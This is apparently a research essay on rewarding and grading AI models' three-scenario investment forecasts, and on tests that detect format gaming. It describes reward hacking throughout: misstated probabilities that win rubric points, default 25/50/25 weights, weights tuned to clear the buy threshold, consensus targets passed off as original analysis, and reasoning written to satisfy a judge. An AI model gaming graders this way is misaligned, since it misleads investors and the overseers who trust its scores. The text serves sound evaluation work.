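Rewarding a model for stating a conviction level is harmless by comparison, because every valid number earns the same points. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves more generally that a penalty for bad format doesn't change the best forecast if the penalty is zero for every valid forecast.

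A judge can also add an unintended conviction bonus. Suppose a judge gives answers that state 100% an average of 10 more points out of 100 than answers that state 50%, with the bonus rising steadily in between. If the reward is the rubric score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, plus the negative Brier score, the bonus has the same effect as a *b* of 0.2. Fein and colleagues found that some reward models prefer wrong answers without a hedge, so the risk is realistic.

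### Combining the two kinds of score

The simplest way to combine the scores is to add them. Bansal and colleagues added an automatic measure of search results to a rubric score from a judge, which improved the results by up to 6% over pass-or-fail rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study in which a mixture of checkable and rubric rewards worked better than either alone. But that study used the two rewards for different kinds of questions, so it doesn't show what happens when they conflict on the same answer.

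Rewarding a model for convincing reasons could give it a strong incentive to misstate its probabilities in an investment call. Misstating a probability by 45 percentage points worsens the expected Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast by about 0.20. If the Brier and rubric scores are added with equal weight, a 20-point rubric row is worth the same amount. The model could therefore gain by misstating its odds considerably if different odds made it easier to write a convincing reason. Hiding the scenario probabilities and the conviction level from the judge would reduce this incentive, though the reasons might still reveal them.

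A second design is a gate, where the outcome score counts only if the answer meets certain conditions. *FutureWorld* (2026), which trains forecasting agents on live questions, gives any answer without a valid probability a reward of −1, the worst possible Brier result. For an investment call, the gate could require the answer to pass the four rubric rows that code checks.

The next table compares the two designs for three invented answers, assuming that the weights apply to the grader's fixed price ranges and that the supplier's share ends the year at $70. The outcome score is 1 minus half the Brier score, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

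| Answer | Rubric score | Outcome score | Average of both | Outcome score with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researched hold, 30/50/20 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| The same, with the expected value miscalculated | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Template buy, 25/50/25 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The average barely penalizes the arithmetic error, while the gate rules it out. But the gate does little to encourage good reasons, because the template scores almost as well as the researched hold. If the share had finished above $130, the template would have scored higher.

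A gate that penalizes errors by multiplying the reward by a number below 1 works only when the reward is positive. Bansal and colleagues apply such a gate to part of their reward when a query is badly formed. Multiplying a negative Brier score of −0.78 by 0.4 would raise the reward to −0.31, so the model would learn to make the error that the gate is meant to penalize. Converting the score to a positive scale first, as in the table, avoids this.

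A gate can also include a judge's check of the reasoning. *Trade-R1* (2026) uses such a check to filter rewards based on market returns, so that a profitable trade with poor reasoning earns less, and reports that the method transferred better to a different market. This is a reasonable way to handle lucky trades, but it reintroduces the judge's errors. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's conclusion may not follow from its written steps. A model could therefore learn to write reasoning that passes the check while getting its odds some other way.

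The third design uses separate training stages. *QianfanHuijin Technical Report* (2025) describes a financial model that was trained in several stages, including one with strict rules for calculations and another that combined rules with a judge. For investment calls, a developer could train on the rubric now and on outcomes as they become known. The developer then doesn't have to decide how many rubric points a better forecast is worth, but a later stage can undo what the model learned in an earlier one. Damani and colleagues saw something similar when they added a short first stage of worked examples to their mathematics training. Calibration improved, but accuracy on unrelated questions fell significantly.

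Nobody seems to have compared the three designs on the same forecasting task. If a developer trains in stages, it is probably better to reward outcomes last, so that a judge's preference for confident answers can't distort the probabilities afterwards. The written reasons might then deteriorate, as the gibberish in the Polymarket experiment suggests. The developer could keep the code gate in every stage and grade a sample of the reasons with a judge that isn't used in training.

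## How models game the format, and tests that catch it

A model can fill in every field of a three-scenario call without forecasting anything. Training on a rubric would make such shortcuts more common if they scored well, but a model that wasn't trained on the rubric can take them too. Nearly every shortcut resembles something an honest analyst might do for a particular company, so a single answer is rarely strong evidence of gaming. A grader can detect the pattern by comparing answers across dozens of companies, or by changing the question and comparing the answers.

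### Scenarios that cancel out

The template answer about the industrial supplier gave prices of $80, $110 and $140 with weights of 25/50/25. Its expected value was $110, exactly its base price. This always happens when the bear and bull prices are equally far from the base price and equally likely. If the prices are *b* − *x*, *b* and *b* + *x*, and the outer weights are both *w*, the expected value is:

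*w*(*b* − *x*) + (1 − 2*w*)*b* + *w*(*b* + *x*) = *b*

Neither *x* nor *w* affects the result. The rule would still have given a buy if the template had used bear and bull prices of $10 and $210, or weights of 5/90/5. The answer gets points for prices, weights and a consistent recommendation, but the recommendation depends on a single price target. The outer scenarios matter under a rule that limits the bear-case loss, but not under one that only requires a minimum return.

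More generally, the bull and bear scenarios move the expected value away from the base price by the bull weight times the bull price's distance above the base, minus the bear weight times the bear price's distance below it. For the share with bear, base and bull prices of $55, $110 and $150 and weights of 30%, 50% and 20%, the adjustment is 0.20 × $40 − 0.30 × $55, or −$8.50, which reduces the 10% gain in the base scenario to an expected gain of 1.5%. A grader can calculate this adjustment for every call, whereas a check for exact symmetry alone would miss a model that moves one price by a dollar.

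Balanced scenarios can be honest. A regulator's decision, for example, might add or remove about the same amount of a utility's profit. But adjustments near zero for hundreds of companies would be hard to believe, because lawsuits, lost customers and new products seldom balance so evenly. The grader should look at how much the adjustment varies across companies, not at its average, because large adjustments in opposite directions cancel out. Morgan Stanley's base prices were close to the middle of the range on average, but individual prices could still have been far from it.

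### The same weights for every company

A model that gives 25/50/25 to every company gets full marks for its weights, and a judge who reads one answer at a time can't see the repetition. Nobody seems to have measured how often models do this, so it remains a conjecture. The closest evidence is about the confidence levels models give for their answers to quiz questions.

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. GPT-5.2 gave 95 on 42% of questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of them, but only 79% of those answers were correct, so easy questions don't explain the repetition.

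Multiples of 5 made up 94% of GPT-5.2's responses, although they are 21 of the 101 possible numbers. Their share fell on unusual scales, but it was still 58% on a scale from 3 to 38, where a fifth of the numbers are multiples of 5. On one dataset, it was 88% even when the researchers raised the setting that makes a model's wording more random.

*Grounding Investor Views* (Florencio, 2026) provides an example closer to investment. It proposes using language models with the Black-Litterman method, which combines an investor's views with the returns implied by market prices. GPT-4o, now an old model, read profiles of two invented companies and assigned each one bullish, bearish and neutral probabilities. The text reports a neutral probability of 25% for both companies, which Florencio attributes to "symmetric residual uncertainty" in their profiles. GPT-4o may instead tend to put 25% on whatever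 is left over.

The numbers may not have matched, though. The paper's table lists bullish, bearish and neutral probabilities of 60/15/25 for one company and 20/50/30 for the other. The paper's confidence of 0.063 for the second company follows from those figures, so the table is probably right and the text wrong. Even a real match would be weak evidence, because all six numbers are multiples of 5, and a model that picked at random from 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 35% would choose the same number for two companies a fifth of the time.

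A model can also give sensible reasons for weights that barely affect the answer. *Analytica* (2026) describes a system that splits a question into smaller claims and combines their probabilities. In one example, which compares buying a share with betting against it, the system gave four claims weights of 20%, 30%, 30% and 15%, each with a one-line justification, plus a fixed 5%. The resulting probability was 87.2%, compared with 85.3% if the four claims had been weighted equally. These weights apply to arguments rather than scenarios, but a reader could be similarly impressed by reasons for scenario weights that make little difference.

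People who write prompts evidently expect models to fall back on default probabilities. Daloopa warns against 25/50/25 in its instruction, and *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a training environment for forecasting agents, warns against "a reflexive uniform split" in its prompt. These warnings don't show how often models use such defaults.

### Round numbers are not the problem

Honest forecasters also round their probabilities. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews research showing that people use multiples of 5 to signal that a number is approximate. In a worked example in *Sizing the bets in a focused portfolio* (2024), an investor assigns five companies base-case weights of 60%, 45%, 50%, 70% and 85%, which are all round but vary widely.

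*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a study in which typical human forecasters favoured multiples of 10% and the best ones used single percentage points, but it cautions that finer numbers don't automatically improve scores. Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20, equivalent to steps of 5 percentage points, made every model's confidence slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

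Models also don't have a general preference for round numbers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions avoided round numbers when picking a number, and practically never chose a multiple of 10 on a range up to 100. Models may give round probabilities because people often write them that way, though that is a guess.

A grader should therefore check whether the same weights recur across companies, rather than whether the weights are round numbers. Even if all three weights are multiples of 5, the base weight is from 40% to 60%, and neither outer weight is below 10%, there are 35 possible sets of weights, so rounding alone wouldn't make one set dominate. Repetition is legitimate if the prices are the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, because the same weights are then correct for every company. In that case, the grader should examine the prices instead.

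A subtler default is to base the weights on one obvious fact. *One Size Fits None* (2026) fitted simple statistical models to language models' advice on dividing a client's money among investments. For most of the language models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive power, and income accounted for very little. A grader could try to predict the bear weight from the company's industry, size and past volatility. If the prediction is nearly perfect, the language model's research on the company isn't affecting its weights.

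### Weights chosen to fit the recommendation

A model can decide on a buy first and then choose weights that satisfy the 8% rule, as the earlier move from 25/50/25 to 23/50/27 did. The recommendation then follows from the weights, so it passes the code's check.

Over many calls, this would leave a cluster of expected returns just above the threshold. If 30 of 200 calls had expected returns between 8% and 10% but only 5 were between 6% and 8%, the gap would need an explanation. Asking the model only about shares that already looked attractive could raise expected returns without any gaming, but it shouldn't produce a sharp jump at 8%.

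Asking for the weights before the model sees the rule, as suggested earlier, works best in a separate conversation, because within a single answer the model may already have settled on its advice while reasoning. A grader can also ask about the same company with buy thresholds of 5% and 12%. The weights should stay the same, apart from ordinary variation between runs, because the company's prospects don't depend on the threshold.

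### Ranges too wide to fail or too narrow to matter

A model can earn the points for giving three prices even if its range is far too wide or too narrow. For a $100 share, a bear price of $5 and a bull price of $400 will contain almost any result. Qin and Andriushchenko make the same point with an infinite range, which would always contain the answer. Prices of $98, $101 and $104 meet any limit on bear-case losses, and the model doesn't have to describe a serious loss. The interval score penalizes both ranges, but only after the outcome is known.

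On the day of the forecast, a grader can compare the spread between scenarios with the share's past price swings, or with the swings implied by its option prices, and require an explanation if the spread is less than half or more than twice that benchmark. Some spreads outside those limits will be justified. The range should be narrow when a company has accepted a takeover offer at $102 and the deal is nearly certain. A company awaiting drug trial results may need a wider range than its small past price swings suggest.

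The grader can also ask for an 80% range and a 95% range in separate conversations. If a model gives the same bear and bull prices both times, its percentages mean very little. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked three models for different levels of confidence, the ranges widened, but not by enough.

### A base case copied from the consensus

A model that copies the consensus, the average of analysts' published forecasts, gets a respectable base case with a source, and may even present the number as its own. *Fin-Bias* (2026) includes an example from a model that was given an analyst's view of Bank of America. The model answered "bullish" and wrote that "we believe" the shares were attractive with a target of $30, then noted that the $30 target was the analyst's.

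Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) show in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* why resembling the analysts is a poor measure of quality. They tested 13 fairly small models on 45,964 quarterly reports by American companies from 2001 to 2024. For the earnings forecasts, the models predicted next quarter's profit per share both directly and as an adjustment to the analysts' consensus.

| | Direct forecast | Adjustment to the consensus |
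|---|---|---|
| Forecasts inside the analysts' range | 41.1% | 59.5% |
| Average position among analysts (50 is the middle) | 43.4 | 54.3 |

Starting from the consensus put more forecasts inside the analysts' range, but it also increased their average error against the profits that companies later reported. The increase, 10.8 in units of profit per share, is hard to interpret because the prompt limited adjustments to 3 in either direction. The consensus itself must therefore have been much less accurate on average than the direct forecasts, probably because of a few extreme or wrongly scaled figures.

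Comparisons with individual analysts, which are less sensitive to such figures, show a smaller effect. The share of forecasts that beat the median analyst barely changed, while the share that beat the best analyst fell by 7.4 percentage points. The forecasts looked more professional without becoming more accurate. The prompt told the models to keep the adjustment near zero unless the report gave strong reasons for a change, so this isn't evidence that models copy the consensus unprompted.

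A model games the format when it presents the consensus price target as the result of its own analysis. Using the consensus can be honest, especially if the model finds no edge. To measure how much a model copies, a grader can change the consensus target for an invented company from $110 to $130 and leave everything else the same. If the model's base-case price also rises by $20, the model is copying. A rise of $5 could be reasonable, since analysts may know something the brief leaves out.

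Another remedy is to hide the number from the model. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) tests models on prediction-market questions using saved search results, and removes any result that shows the market's own price for the question. For investment calls, a grader could likewise withhold price targets, and use code to recalculate the base-case price from the revenue, profit margin and valuation multiple in the answer.

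### A conviction level unconnected to the numbers

A model can write "conviction: 75" beside any set of weights and earn the points. The system described in *FinDebate* did nearly this by design, because its prompt already contained the conviction levels. Even when a model chooses the number itself, the number may depend as much on the wording of the question as on the evidence. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) measured confidence in the same answers in three formats. The correlations between formats were all well below 0.60, and one was slightly negative.

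The simplest remedy is to define conviction as a probability that can be calculated from the scenario weights. For example, if conviction means the chance of finishing above the bear range, it must equal 100% minus the bear weight, and code can check that.

A grader can check labels such as "high conviction" with a test from *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026). The researchers gave a model a probability, asked for a word or short phrase to describe it, and then asked what probability that phrase meant. They did this five times for each of 30 probabilities. If a model describes 60% as "high conviction" but then interprets "high conviction" as 85%, it will mislead its readers.

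Stated conviction can legitimately differ from the scenario weights if it describes the quality of the evidence. The grader can test whether it does by cutting the number of comparable cases in the brief from 6,000 to 60. Conviction should then fall, even if the weights stay the same.

### Three growth rates

Some scenarios differ only in a growth rate. Suppose a share will pay a $5 dividend next year and investors require a 10% return. If dividends grow forever at a constant rate, the share is worth $5 divided by the gap between 10% and that rate. Growth rates of 4%, 5% and 6% give values of $83, $100 and $125.

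With weights of 25/50/25, the expected value is about $102. The upside is larger than the downside, so the scenarios seem to reflect a view about the company, but the skew comes entirely from the formula. A check for symmetrical prices would miss this.

A grader can spot the trick by deleting the numbers and the words "slow", "medium" and "fast" from the three descriptions. If the remaining text is identical, the scenarios have no separate causes. Traffic growth may be the only thing that matters for a toll road, but an honest answer would still explain what could slow it, such as a new railway line.

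### A set of seven tests

The tests below use about 100 companies from different industries. Each question goes to the model in a new conversation, with a brief in the same format. No study has established the pass marks, which are only starting points. A developer should first run the tests on calls by good human analysts and loosen any pass mark that those analysts miss.

| Test | Procedure | Suggested pass mark |
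|---|---|---|
| Commonest weights | Count how often each set of three weights appears | No set appears for more than 25 of 100 companies |
| Effect of the outer scenarios | Subtract the base price from the expected value | The difference exceeds 2% of the share price for at least half the companies |
| Spread and volatility | Compare each spread with one calculated from past price swings | A rank correlation of at least 0.6, and spreads that widen at least half as much as the benchmark |
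| One new fact | Add one adverse, favourable or neutral fact to the brief | The expected value moves the right way for 90% of companies, and by more than after a neutral fact |
| Weights first | Ask for the weights alone, then for full calls with buy thresholds of 5% and 12% | The average bear weight changes by less than 2 points |
| Repeated sampling | Ask the same question ten times for each company | Bear weights vary at least twice as much between companies as between runs |
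| Default weights | Replace the model's weights with its own average weights and rescore | The original weights score better by at least two standard errors |

The tests work best together, though only the last requires outcome data. A model could pass the first by adding a few random points to its usual weights, but those points would change from run to run, so it would probably fail the repeated sampling test. Because a model could game a single test this way, a developer should avoid using any one of them alone as a training reward.

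### Adding one fact

The researched answer about the supplier based its 30% bear weight on 12 lapses among 40 similar contracts. Suppose the grader changes the brief to report 24 lapses. The bear weight rises to 60%, the bull case keeps its 2/7 share of the remaining 40%, or about 11%, and the base case gets the other 29%. At the same three prices, the expected value falls from $101.50 to about $82, and the hold becomes a sell. This version tests the size of the change as well as its direction, although most new facts will only support a test of direction.

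A model might respond by lowering its scenario prices instead of changing its probabilities, so the grader should compare expected values. The brief must also include a statement that the share price has not yet reacted to the news, because an honest forecaster might otherwise assume the $100 price already reflects it. Invented companies are better for this test because a model could reasonably reject a false claim about a real one.

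In simple cases, models can usually move a probability in the right direction when given new information. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models for the probability of a statement about an everyday scene, then asked again in a separate conversation with one extra sentence that made the statement either more or less likely. All 15 model set-ups moved the right way on average, by 16 to 29 points. The scenes came with no correct probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether the moves were too large or too small.

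When the extra sentence began with "Someone said that", 13 of the 15 set-ups moved 2 to 9 points less. A grader who compares adverse and favourable facts should therefore attribute both to the same kind of source.

Trading systems have done worse. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five systems that ran on GPT-4o, using ten well-known American shares at dates in 2022 and 2023. They altered or removed news, replaced price histories, and changed measures such as price-to-earnings ratios. Between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same. Li and colleagues conclude that the systems were largely repeating outcomes that GPT-4o had memorized. That is plausible, but some of the changes may not have justified a different prediction. A buy with an expected return of 20% can remain a buy after moderately bad news, so the scenario weights and prices are a more sensitive test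 than the recommendation.

Random variation can also look like a response. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) ran the same small forecasting model twice without changing anything. Its probabilities moved by an average of 6 points, and 12% of its forecasts flipped. The paper also tried five balanced articles as a placebo, to account for the effect of simply adding text. An investment test could add a neutral fact to the brief, such as a move to a new head office, and average several runs of each version.

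### Stable answers and skilled answers

Repeated runs often disagree even when the model and data are the same. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, two runs on the same simulated data reached opposite conclusions 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. Qwen3-32B was much less stable. In samples with nothing to find, all three of its runs agreed only 45% of the time.

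But perfect agreement doesn't prove skill, since a model that always answers 25/50/25 agrees with itself every time. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) proves a related result for three models that share a bias toward buying. As the bias grows, they all recommend buying nearly every stock, so the accuracy of their unanimous buys approaches the proportion of stocks that rise. If 55% of stocks rise, about 55% of those buys will be right.

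*Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (2026) therefore scores stability separately from whether the advice obeys its constraints and whether it agrees with a fixed set of rules. The repeated sampling test similarly separates variation between runs from variation between companies. If a model's bear weights typically vary by 3 points between runs and by 8 points between companies, most of the difference between two companies reflects something in their briefs. If both figures are 3 points, the difference may be noise. The between-company figure should be calculated from each company's average over its ten runs, so that noise doesn't inflate it.

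### Rescoring with default weights

A model can pass all of these checks and still assign worthless weights. Once the outcomes are known, the last test compares the Brier score of the model's weights with that of a baseline that gives every company the same weights. The model must assign its weights to price ranges that the grader has fixed. The best baseline uses the model's own average weights across the companies, because 25/50/25 might be wrong for the whole market and therefore too easy to beat.

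Tao and colleagues report a similar baseline for yes-or-no questions. Always answering 50% scores 0.250, while the market's initial prices scored 0.215 on 144 questions. Every model they tested on the saved evidence did worse than the market. A model that scored 0.230 on those questions would have beaten the constant guess without showing that it added anything to the market price.

If the model's weights are exactly right, its expected advantage over the default is the sum of the squared differences between its weights and the default weights. Suppose the default, which is the model's average, is 25/50/25, and the model gives one company 45/40/15. The advantage is 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.10², or 0.06. If the model's weights typically differ from the default by that much, about 100 independent calls are enough for the advantage to reach twice its standard error. If they are typically as close to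 the default as 30/50/20, the test needs the nearly 800 calls calculated earlier. A cautious model can therefore fail this test for lack of data even if its weights are good.

### The spread test on ten companies

The invented data below illustrate the spread test. Every share costs $100, and the grader has asked for the 10th and 90th percentiles of its price in a year. The benchmark is the 80% range from the earlier lognormal model, with a median of $100. At 15% volatility, for example, that range runs from about $83 to $121, a spread of $39 when calculated from the unrounded prices.

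| Company | Volatility | Benchmark spread | Model's spread | Rank of model's spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity utility | 15% | $39 | $55 | 2 |
| Food maker | 18% | $47 | $62 | 6 |
| Insurer | 22% | $57 | $50 | 1 |
| Railway | 25% | $65 | $60 | 4 |
| Hotel chain | 28% | $73 | $70 | 9 |
| Parts supplier | 32% | $84 | $58 | 3 |
| Software firm | 36% | $96 | $64 | 7 |
| Airline | 42% | $113 | $66 | 8 |
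| Chip designer | 50% | $137 | $61 | 5 |
| Drug developer | 65% | $187 | $75 | 10 |

The companies are in order of volatility, so their volatility ranks run from 1 to 10. The grader subtracts the two ranks for each company, squares the differences and adds them up, which gives 62. The rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 62 ÷ (10 × 99), or 0.62. Only about 3% of random orderings would do as well, so the model passes the first half of the test and can apparently tell risky companies from safe ones to some extent.

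The model fails the second half of the test. The benchmark spread averages $56 for the five calmest companies and $123 for the five most volatile, an increase of about 120%. The model's spread rises from $59 to $65, or 9%, but the pass mark is about 60%. The model puts the companies in roughly the right order but gives them all nearly the same spread.

Suppose the utility's range is $76 to $131 and the drug developer's is $70 to $145. Each range is supposed to have an 80% chance of containing the final price, but under the lognormal model the chance is 93% for the utility and 42% for the drug developer. The grader should read the model's reasons before concluding that the drug developer's range is a default. If the company's main trial ended last month, past volatility may overstate the remaining risk, but such events are unlikely to explain the narrow ranges of all five volatile companies.
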